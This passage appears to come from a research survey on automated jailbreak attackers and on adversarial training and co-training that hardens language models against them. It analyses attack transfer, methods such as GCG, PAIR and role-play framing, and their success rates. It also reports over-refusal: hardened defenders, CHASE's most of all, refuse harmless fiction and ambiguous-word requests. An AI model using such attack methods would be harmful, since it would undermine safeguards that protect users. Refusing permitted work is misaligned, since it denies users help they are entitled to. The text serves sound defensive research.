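Stored attacks did much worse in an experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026). The attackers were general-purpose models prompted to attack, with no special training for it. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker had up to 15 rounds to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could read the target's earlier replies, but the target started afresh each round.

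Jain and colleagues took 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed each one three times on all three targets. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on their original target, but in only 11.8% on the others.

The 11.8% is an average over pairs of models with very different rates. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 72% of trials, slightly more often than on GPT-5.4 itself. Sequences found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5% of trials. Gemini was the easiest target overall and supplied 38 of the 62 sequences, so most of the attempts in the average went from an easier target to a harder one. Giving each source model equal weight raises the average to 17.5%.

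AmpleGCG showed a similar pattern in 2024, when suffixes from Llama-2 often worked on the weaker Vicuna but suffixes from Vicuna failed on Llama-2. The results of Yin and colleagues may partly fit this pattern too. Their attacker, trained against a fairly robust model, did very well on some other models but poorly on the more robust GPT-5.6-Sol.

### What the weights can add

The 11.8% for replayed attacks is not directly comparable with the 21.8% to 95.4% for the attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra, because the tasks, models and numbers of attempts all differ. The trained attacker also never reads the target's replies, and its instructions are the same for every target. So for any given case, its prompts come from the same distribution whether the target is GPT-5.6-Terra or GPT-6-Luna. Someone could store ten of them in advance and expect the same success rate. The transfer result therefore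 shows that the attacker writes prompts that work on many models, not that it adapts to each one.

Training could still produce prompts that transfer better than those of Jain and colleagues. Their attackers adapted to one target in one scenario and stopped at the first success, which may have depended on luck or a quirk of that model. An attacker trained on 180 cases against several targets gets more reward for methods that work repeatedly. Replaying the stored successful prompts from both kinds of attacker on the same new models and cases could test this explanation.

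The weights have a clearer advantage over stored prompts when the task changes. A stored injection usually names one action and fits one context, while a trained attacker can write a new injection for a task it has never encountered. It can also produce new wording after a developer blocks the old prompts. The Muse-Spark experiment showed that a few successes on a new target are enough to restart training. Stored prompts could also help restart training if someone fine-tuned a new attacker on them.

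An attacker that reads a target's replies might carry over a more general way of finding weaknesses to other models. Jain and colleagues tested attackers with a limit of 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while those that could not see them never succeeded. These attackers had no special training, but training could improve this skill. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that was trained together with its targets and queries a model while preparing an attack. The attacks that an early version found against one model did not always work on others, but the finished attacker could find new attacks on models it had not trained against.

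## Hardening a target model on generated attacks

A developer can use an attacker model to make the target model more resistant, by training the target to refuse the attacks. Researchers usually write this adversarial training as a minimization over a worst case:

min over φ of E_x [max over x′ ∈ N(x) of L_φ(x′)].

Here φ stands for the target model's parameters, x is a harmful request, and N(x) is the set of allowed attacks based on x, such as x followed by any suffix of 20 tokens. The inner step searches for the attack with the highest loss. The outer step changes φ so that this highest loss is low on average over requests.

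For a model that writes text, it isn't enough to make one harmful answer unlikely, because the model could write a different one. *MixAT* (2025) describes the usual solution, a loss that also rewards a safe answer:

L_φ(x′) = log p_φ(y_harmful | x′) − log p_φ(y_safe | x′).

This is high when the model is likely to comply and unlikely to refuse. Training adds a term for ordinary conversations, since otherwise a model could do very well by refusing everything.

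Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text. An attack that a search or generator finds has at most the maximum loss, so training on it only pushes down a lower bound on the worst case. The bound can become very low while a worse attack remains undiscovered.

### Where the computation goes

The worst attack depends on φ, so each update to the model can make earlier attacks obsolete, and the search has to run again. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much computation this takes. The paper reproduced R2D2, a 2024 method that trains on GCG suffixes, for classifiers instead of chat models. One classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attack succeeds if its suffix flips a correct label. For each of the three models tested, updating the model took less than 3% of the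 computation.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the published settings imply 17,000 search steps with 128 candidate suffixes each, or almost 2.2 million passes through the model. Training on the results took the equivalent of about 12,000 passes, or 0.6% as many, even though the searches were short, with at most 23 steps per input.

Because updating the model takes so little of the computation, a more efficient source of attacks could save nearly all of it. At 20.6 minutes per search, GCG would need almost 690 hours to produce 2,000 attacks. AdvPrompter needs about 33 processor-hours, nearly all of them for training the attacker. But unless the developer also retrains the attacker, its attacks will be tailored to the target model as it was before hardening.

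### Which past attacks to replay

R2D2 reduces the number of searches by reusing old attacks. In each round of their version, He, Lin and colleagues searched for attacks on 200 inputs and added the new attacks to a permanent pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, 80% of them attacks from the pool and 20% clean inputs.

The probability of sampling each attack depends on its rank, which favors high loss and recency. This probability falls exponentially with rank, at a rate of 0.005 per place, so an attack is half as likely to be sampled as one 139 places above it. In a pool of 1,000, the last attack is less than 1% as likely to be sampled as the first.

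Selecting by recency favors the attacks that best fit the current model, while selecting by high loss favors those it still gets wrong. If the losses are kept up to date, ranking by loss also protects against forgetting, because an old attack that starts to work again moves back up the ranking. AdvPrompter's small buffer, however, cannot recover attacks it has discarded.

However, the ranking doesn't account for variety, so near-copies of one difficult attack could dominate the training examples. He, Lin and colleagues took the pool from earlier work as part of a baseline, so their results don't show whether it is better than replaying attacks at random.

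### AdvPrompter's hardening test

Paulus and colleagues hardened Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with one round of generated attacks. For each model, they used the attacker trained against it to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts, then fine-tuned the model to refuse them. The table shows the attacker's success on 104 validation requests and the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

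| Target model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Success, one attempt | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | Success within six attempts | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | MMLU | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Success, one attempt | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Success within six attempts | 93.3% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.4% | 59.1% |

Even with six attempts, the attacker succeeded on only about four requests against Vicuna-7B and two against Mistral-7B. But this attacker had learned from the original models and could not adapt to the hardened ones.

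Paulus and colleagues then continued to train the existing attacker against the hardened models, and found it roughly a third as successful as it had been against the originals. If that ratio applies to both models, the attacker would succeed at the first attempt on about 14% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 20% against Mistral-7B. These figures are a better guide to the hardened models' resistance than 0.9% and 0.0%. They might still be too low, because the researchers did not train a new attacker from scratch, and the existing one started with the kinds of attacks that the models had just learned to resist.

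The success rates also depend on a list of refusal phrases, and the fine-tuning taught the models to write refusals of this kind. The test therefore mostly measures whether they learned to give such refusals to new requests. It doesn't measure whether they also refuse harmless requests. The described training set contained only harmful requests with refusals, and a model can keep its MMLU score and still refuse many ordinary requests.

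### Safety tuning with GFlowNet attacks

Lee and colleagues compared six attackers as sources of training prompts. They took 1,024 prompts from each, had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. They then tested every copy against every attacker, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks by GPT-2 given examples | GFlowNet, exploration only | GFlowNet, then retraining |
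|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on known attacks | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-2 given examples | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet, exploration only | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The table leaves out the copy tuned on the PPO attacker's prompts, because several of its published figures repeat those of the untuned model, apparently by mistake.

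Only training on prompts from the full GFlowNet method made the target model much harder to attack. Training on the explorer's prompts barely reduced the explorer's own success, probably because the model already refused almost 90% of them and had little to learn from them. The REINFORCE attacks were effective but nearly identical. The full GFlowNet method supplied about 870 working attacks that were also varied, and hardening seems to need both effectiveness and variety.

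Lee and colleagues emphasize that their hardened model resists attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods. The evidence for this is weak because REINFORCE and PPO scored zero against all six tuned copies. PPO had never succeeded against the untuned model either, and REINFORCE's single prompt was easy to block. The fall from 18.3% to 1.7% for GPT-2 given examples is better evidence of transfer. Still, all six attackers were versions of GPT-2 trained on the same collections of harmful prompts, so their attacks may be similar in style.

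Scores on six general benchmarks changed by about one point or less. As with AdvPrompter, these benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, so the model may have resisted more attacks partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

### Does the model learn to resist attacks or to recognize a style?

Attacks from one generator share features besides harmfulness, which may include a typical length, recurring phrases or a way of framing the request. A target model can reduce its training loss by refusing any prompt with these features, but it would then resist few attacks from other sources. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) points out that an attacker trained for reward can keep exploiting one successful rewording. The target model may then learn to resist only a few kinds of attack from thousands of examples.

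A simple way to check a hardened model is to try a different kind of attack from the one it was trained on. *MixAT* reports such tests on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with 40 harmful requests. A version trained on GCG suffixes resisted GCG on all 40, but paraphrases written with a fixed set of persuasion strategies broke it on 65% of them. When the model was trained on such paraphrases instead, they succeeded on only 2.5% of requests, while GCG succeeded on 55%. Yun and colleagues found that even two GFlowNet attackers can differ enough that resistance to one may not fully carry over to the other.

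A harder test is to train a new attacker against the hardened model, since the new attacker can develop its own style. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes such a test for each combination of target model and defense. A new attacker trains from scratch on 15 harmful behaviors and is then tested on 85 others. A defense that recognizes only familiar attacks should do well against fixed templates but badly against these attackers. Testing on unseen behaviors also helps to distinguish a general weakness in the defended model from tricks that work on only a few requests.

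He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections against several existing defenses on Qwen3-4B. The success rate of the strongest attack, averaged over defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of this rise may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones.

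One defense trains the attacker with a reward for strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover. The target model then trains on the recorded successful attacks and learns to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the trained model, but these rates reflect the combined effect of the more varied attacks and the reasoning.

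A developer could also have AdvPrompter write suffixes for harmless questions and check whether the hardened model refuses the questions more often with the suffixes than without. If it does, it has probably learned to refuse the style of the suffixes. Paulus and colleagues report no such test.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Another shortcut avoids writing attacks at all. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and adversarial training can alter these numbers directly. If e(x) is the sequence of embeddings for a request, the inner step looks for a small change δ:

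max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_φ(e(x) + δ).

Numbers can change gradually, so the gradient gives the direction in which to move all of them at once. About ten steps are enough, and each takes one forward and one backward pass instead of testing 128 candidates. A related method, latent adversarial training, alters the model's internal states in a later layer.

Most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, so the model may spend much of its training on attacks that no user could send. It can also miss attacks that users could send, because a paraphrase may lie far outside the small region around the original request.

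He, Lin and colleagues found that this shortcut worked very well on the film reviews. GCG flipped 97% of an undefended Llama-3.1-8B classifier's correct labels, 58% after R2D2 and only 2% after latent training, which used less than a twentieth of R2D2's computation. But on a password-matching task with a smaller model, GCG succeeded 88% of the time after latent training and 4% after R2D2. The inputs for that task have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix changes them a lot, probably more than latent training's small perturbations prepared the model for. All these GCG searches ran for only ten steps, so a stronger search might succeed more often against either defense.

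MixAT combines the two approaches by making a small change to the embeddings of a paraphrase:

N(x) = {x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

The paraphrase moves the search to a different region, and the gradient steps then find a bad case nearby. Some training batches use the original request, so the model trains on both. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. XSTest tests for over-refusal, and its column shows how often the model answered harmless requests.

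| Training attacks | Paraphrases | GCG | At least one of seven attacks | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embedding changes only | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases and embedding changes, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes added | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Using both kinds of attack clearly helps. It is less clear that combining them in a single attack makes the model more robust, since the difference between 22.5% and 15% is only three of 40 requests. On this model, the combined version has a much larger advantage in answering harmless requests. Adding GCG suffixes reduced successful attacks by another three, but training took eight times as much compute.

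Over-refusal remains a serious problem. MixAT lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's XSTest score from 98% to 40% but its MMLU score by less than two points. The small MMLU losses in the AdvPrompter test are therefore not good evidence that hardening did almost no harm to the model.

### Covering more of the possible prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that better worst-case search around each training prompt cannot fix a training set that leaves out most of the ways people ask for things. Write ℓ_φ(x) for the highest loss near a prompt x, and q for the distribution of prompts that could lead to harmful answers. The goal is to minimize

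R(φ) = E_{x∼q}[ℓ_φ(x)],

but training can only minimize the average over a finite set of prompts. One error comes from failing to find the worst case near each prompt, and another from having prompts that represent q badly. A model can therefore resist an optimized suffix and still answer a simple rewording or translation of the same request.

To cover q better, they used the diffusion attack to write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors, kept the 16 most effective for each, and applied embedding changes to these during training. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

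| Training attacks | GCG | Random spelling changes | Diffusion prompts | At least one of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding changes only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with embedding changes | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |

Each kind of training alone left a large gap, and combining them mostly closed both gaps. This is good evidence that coverage matters as well as local worst cases.

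The number and quality of training prompts both mattered. Training on 16 prompts per behavior instead of 1 reduced the success of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%, in a version of the model that seems to have refused slightly more harmless requests than the one in the table. When Hu and colleagues used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 best, diffusion prompts succeeded 61% of the time. Training on one effective prompt per behavior therefore worked better than training on 16 weak ones, which fits the finding that Gemma-2b-it learned little from attacks it already refused.

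They also prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, the risk on generated prompts differs from R(φ) by at most 2Mε, where ε is the average total variation distance between the true distribution of prompts for a harmful reply and the diffusion model's. The reasoning and the weakness are the same as for SALSA's bound.

The objection about a generator's style applies here too. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding diffusion prompts to embedding training helped mainly against diffusion prompts. The success rate of another attack, in which a language model rewrites requests, fell from 13% to 8%, but that of GCG rose from 4% to 8%. The evidence is somewhat better on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where the success rate fell from 9% to 5% for GCG, from 14% to 0% for the rewriting attack, and from 11% to 2% for random spelling changes. None of the five attacks used a generator trained against the hardened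 model. Training one from scratch would better test whether the diffusion prompts taught the model to resist unfamiliar attacks.

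## Training attacker and defender together

An attacker model learns the weaknesses of one version of a target model, so it becomes less effective once a developer trains the target to refuse its attacks. Training the attacker further can partly restore its success, as AdvPrompter's hardening test showed.

A developer could keep retraining the attacker and hardening the target in turn. Co-training combines these rounds into a single process. Some methods alternate, training one model while the other stays fixed, and others train both at every step. Researchers usually call the target model the defender in this setting because it is learning too.

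Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, analyze co-training as a game. Their system, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025 and uses self-play, in which a single model learns both roles. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model gives the exchange a score r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it:

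min over attackers of max over defenders of E[r].

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0 and that only harmful replies score less. A defender can always refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If the defender scored below that average on any prompt, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the defender can't score below 0 on any prompt.

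In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium. If the defender's replies vary, the proof covers only the average score for each prompt, so the defender may still occasionally give a harmful reply. The result also depends on a reward model that detects harm. A defender that refuses everything would satisfy the proof's safety condition, so Self-RedTeam also rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request.

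### How co-training can go wrong

One possible failure is cycling. Suppose an attacker can disguise requests by framing them as fiction or by misspelling words. It uses fiction until the defender learns to refuse those requests, then switches to misspellings. While the defender learns to refuse the misspelled requests, it gets worse at refusing the fictional ones, and the attacker switches back. Each model keeps adapting to the other, but neither gets better overall. The reward curves may not show this, so a better check is to test saved attackers from every stage of training against saved defenders from every stage.

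The attacker can also come to rely on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, GPT-4o classified 86.3% of its attacks as the same one of 35 tactics. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Training the defender along with the attacker may only delay the attacker's loss of diversity. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared an attacker facing a frozen defender with one whose defender kept learning. After 12 iterations, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 50% of its original value with the frozen defender and 89% with the learning one. Tava suspects the loss comes from the reward, which counts only success. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures,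 so training kept moving the attacker toward what had already worked. Each condition had only one run.

The defender can lose its resistance to old attacks. If the attacker stops producing one kind of attack, the defender no longer trains against it, and later updates can undo what it learned. An attacker with little variety makes this worse because the defender trains mostly against the same few attacks.

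### DACE's definition of forgetting

DACE, a co-training method from November 2026, tries to prevent both the attacker's collapse and the defender's forgetting. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, call the second problem adversarial forgetting. Let H(t₀) be the set of attacks that worked at training step t₀, and let ASR_t(x) be the probability that attack x works on the defender at a later step t. They define

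F(t₀, t) = average over x in H(t₀) of [ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)],

and say that the defender has forgotten if F exceeds a chosen tolerance.

This definition misses some forgetting because it compares the defender with its state when the attacks were working. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 50% at step 300. The defender has lost most of the resistance it gained, but F(100, 300) is −10 points, which counts as an improvement. Comparing the final rate with the lowest earlier one would show a 45-point loss.

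### An archive of attacks

DACE trains the attacker and defender as separate models. In each of ten rounds, it updates the attacker 15 times with the defender fixed, then updates the defender 15 times with the attacker fixed. Successful attacks go into an archive that holds up to 4,000. Each defender update uses 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive.

Yu and colleagues also use the archive to encourage variety. They divide attacks into 120 strategies, each combining one of 12 categories of harm, such as privacy or violent crime, with one of 10 styles, such as role play, slang or hypothetical questions. The attacker states which strategy it is using and earns a bonus for strategies that are rare in the archive. The bonus is halved if the attack fails. An attacker could earn the bonus by naming a rare strategy while using a common one, but an independent classifier's label matched the stated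 strategy about 95% of the time.

To choose old attacks for replay, DACE estimates how dangerous each one still is. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its threat estimate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

An attack with 8 successes and 2 failures has an estimated success rate of 9/12, or 0.75. With no trials, the estimate would be 0.5. Adding 1 to the successes and 2 to the trials keeps a single result from pushing the estimate to 0 or 1.

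Old results become less relevant as the defender changes, so DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of each round. A stronger decay that halved 8 successes and 2 failures to 4 and 1 would lower the estimate from 0.75 to about 0.71. The ratio of successes to failures is the same, but there is less evidence, so the estimate moves toward 0.5.

A trial counts as a success if at least one of the defender's four replies is unsafe, so an attack that works on 20% of replies succeeds in 59% of trials. The estimate is closer to ASR@4 than to the success rate of a single attempt.

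### Random draws and uncertain attacks

DACE chooses which attacks to replay by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each attack from a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. The distribution's average is the attack's threat estimate, and the distribution is wider when the attack has had fewer trials. DACE therefore sometimes replays attacks it has barely tested, even when their estimates are not among the highest.

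For the attack with 8 successes and 2 failures, most draws fall between about 0.6 and 0.9. For an untried attack, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The untried attack has the higher draw 25% of the time, while a ranking by estimates would always put it second. Decay also widens the distribution, which gives older attacks another chance.

In a large archive, the draws favor uncertain attacks far more strongly. DACE stores an attack only after it has worked, so a new entry starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the archive holds 4,000 such entries, the 32 highest draws will be above about 0.996. An attack with 8 successes and 2 failures is roughly 750 times less likely than a new entry to draw a number that high, and an attack with one success and one failure is about 170 times less likely.

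DACE deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts total more than 2. Yu and colleagues argue that this prevents one lucky refusal from removing a dangerous attack. But in an archive like this, one refusal would make replay very unlikely until the failure decayed.

The real archive may well consist largely of barely tested attacks. Its average estimate stayed between roughly 0.6 and 0.7, but an attack that DACE never replays also starts at 0.67 and stays above 0.6 for six rounds. The average therefore does not show how often replay confirmed old threats, although Yu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that replay keeps confirming them.

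### DACE's results on unseen attacks

Yu and colleagues tested their defenders against automated attacks not used in training. PAIR has a language model rewrite a prompt in response to the target's replies, and TAP does the same along several branches. AutoDAN here is a genetic search, not the method of the same name in AdvPrompter's tests, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies. The table shows success rates on 320 HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. MAGIC is an earlier co-training method with no archive.

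| Attack | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged requests | 25.6% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 42.8% |

DACE did best in every row, but only the gaps for PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are large. The other gaps are three to seven requests, and each defender had only one run. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DACE's average lead over MAGIC was larger, at 11.3 points. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded on 79.1% of requests against the Qwen defender, down from 94.9% for the original model.

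The results look better when the judge is Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier that also supplied the training reward. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, the attack success rate was 6.8% for DACE and 19.8% for MAGIC with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The rates were 25.7% and 26.2% with GPT-4o, and 25.7% and 46.7% with WildGuard, another classifier. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates depend on the training judge. DACE still beat MAGIC in almost all of their comparisons using the other two judges, but its lead on this benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 21 percentage points depending on the judge.

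Yu and colleagues found little sign of cycling when they tested saved attackers against saved defenders. Later defenders resisted every attacker better, and later attackers succeeded more often against every defender. No attacker succeeded on more than 1.88% of requests against a defender from a later round.

Both attackers were tested against four models that neither had trained on. By the end of training, DACE's attacker succeeded on 67.7% of requests and MAGIC's on 14.3%, which is less than half the rate of an untrained attacker. Co-training can therefore make an attacker much weaker even as the defender improves.

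In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the 120 strategy combinations, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But it used them unevenly, and the entropy of its attacks was equivalent to using 32 combinations equally often, compared with 29 for MAGIC's. The equivalent figure for the final archive was about 74, so replay exposed the defender to a broader mix of attacks than the attacker was producing.

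Against stronger models, the trained attacker was mainly useful as part of a search. In a single attempt, it succeeded on 1.9% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.8% against GPT-5.5. When AutoDAN-Turbo used it to write prompts, the success rates rose to 15.0% and 20.9%, compared with 6.9% and 10.0% when the same search used an untrained attacker.

### What happens without replay

To find out what each part of DACE contributes, Yu and colleagues trained versions with one part removed. They also replayed 4,000 attacks, archived around a given step, against the final defender of the same run.

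| Version | WildJailbreak success | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 300 | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 94.0% |
| No replay | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| No variety bonus | 15.0% | 9.4% | 11.7% | 92.4% |

Without replay, attacks from step 100 worked almost twice as often on the final defender as attacks from step 300. If the defender had kept improving, the older attacks should have worked less often, so this is good evidence of forgetting. With replay, the old attacks worked slightly less often than the recent ones.

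The comparison is still imperfect because the attacks come from different runs, and the full version may have trained on some of the same attacks during replay. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since ten rounds allow only 4,800 replays, many of them likely repeats. Holding some archived attacks out of replay would show how much memorization contributes. Replay also adds 32 examples to each update, so a fair control would use 96 new attacks per update instead of 64.

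Replay seems to work well only with a varied archive. Adding it to a method like MAGIC, without the 120 strategies or the variety bonus, lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 17.8%. MAGIC's results ranged from 18.1% to 21.2% across three runs, so the drop could be due to chance. By contrast, removing replay from full DACE raised attack success by 9.2 points. Each of these variants was run once, and the judge was Qwen3Guard.

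### Three other ways to train both sides

Two other methods appeared in June 2026. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and defender in long separate stages. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, which switches between training the two models every ten steps. The table compares them with Self-RedTeam and DACE.

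| Method | Models | Who learns when | What the attacker is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Both roles at every step | Harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests |
| CHASE | Two | Attacker to completion, then defender, for up to three cycles | Detailed, convincing answers that fulfill the original request |
| AdvGRPO | Two | Attacker alone at first, then a switch every 10 steps | Harmful answers and well-written attack prompts |
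| DACE | Two | A switch every 15 steps | As in Self-RedTeam, plus rare strategies |

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training the attacker alongside the defender helps the defender. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct either in self-play or on a fixed set of attacks, adding the same kind of ordinary conversation data in both cases. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. The two defenders did about equally well on DAN, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts that users had shared online.

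Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a small test of the timing of updates. Switching every step instead of every ten raised WildJailbreak success from 21.8% to 22.9% and DAN success from 22.9% to 28.2%. Results varied by five to seven points between the three runs of each version, so the timing may not matter. Starting with an untrained attacker raised WildJailbreak success to 32.1%, but with a standard deviation of 17 points. They explain that defeating a weak attacker is easier than discovering new attacks, so the defender gets ahead early and has little left to learn from.

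Three of the papers harden Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and report results on the same benchmarks. The original model's scores are similar in all three, so a rough comparison seems reasonable. For DACE, the table uses WildGuard's judgments rather than the training judge's.

| Method | WildJailbreak success | DAN success | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
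| AdvGRPO, with a 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
| DACE | 86.3% → 25.7% | 36.7% → 9.0% | 95.2% → 93.6% |

AdvGRPO matches or beats DACE on WildJailbreak without replaying old attacks, but does much worse on DAN. Its attacker collapsed to a few ways of framing requests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this left the defender unprepared for unfamiliar jailbreaks. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices varied did not solve the problem. DACE's bonus for using different strategies looks like a better approach, though nobody has tested it within AdvGRPO.

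These benchmarks use fixed prompts, but Liu and colleagues also ran attacks that search for a weakness in each defender. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, self-play lowered PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. The multi-turn attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

### CHASE and the choice of training attacks

CHASE's attacker receives no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1: how detailed and convincing the target's answer is, and how well it fulfills the original request. An attack that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, while an average would give it 0.5. Multiplying the scores discourages the attacker from replacing a harmful request with a milder one.

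Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. This alone taught it to refuse only 48% of the attacks that had fooled it. It usually complied with these attacks on every try, so it rarely had a refusal to learn from. They therefore sampled many replies, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the defender on them together with ordinary helpful answers.

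The evaluation used five attacks that the defender had not trained on (PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, the PAP persuasion techniques, and translation into less common languages). The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a 43% drop. It fell by more than half on AutoDAN but by only 20% to 28% on PAIR. On one of the two request sets, the score for translation attacks rose from 0.040 to 0.115. After two more cycles, the overall average was 0.115, 76% below the original.

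The researchers repeated the first cycle with PAIR's attacks in place of their own to test whether the source of the attacks mattered. The defender trained on PAIR's attacks lowered the average score by 29%, but most of the gain was on PAIR itself. On the other four attacks, it lowered the average by 9%, compared with 51% for the CHASE defender. This is strong evidence that CHASE's attacks were better training data than PAIR's, although a mixture of known attacks would have been a harder baseline.

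The attacker's raw success rate can also mislead in the later cycles. It rose from 51% to 76% over three cycles, while the attacker's average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender refused fewer of these attacks, but its answers became much less useful to an attacker.

### Refusing fiction along with attacks

CHASE's defender refuses many harmless requests. After the first cycle, it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% for the original Llama model. The defender's answer rate depended heavily on the type of request.

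| Type of harmless request | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts such as games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues explain that the attacker learned to use fiction and role play because they earned high rewards. The defender then learned to refuse requests framed this way. They argue that this may be an acceptable drawback, since earlier research found that 98% of jailbreaks collected from users involved some kind of pretending.

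This explanation is plausible for games and fictional characters, but it does not explain why the defender refused more than half of the requests that only contained an ambiguous word. The defender seems to have learned to refuse alarming words as well as fiction. The harmless training examples may be partly responsible, because they came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and probably included few requests that looked dangerous but were not. The defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca requests, so a test with ordinary requests can easily miss this problem. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

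Self-RedTeam and DACE have the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious, and reward the defender for answering them. AdvGRPO also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, but doesn't rewrite the requests. All three kept their XSTest scores above 93% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The methods and models differ in too many ways to attribute these scores to the harmless examples alone, but training CHASE's defender on suspicious-looking harmless requests would be an easy way to test their effect.

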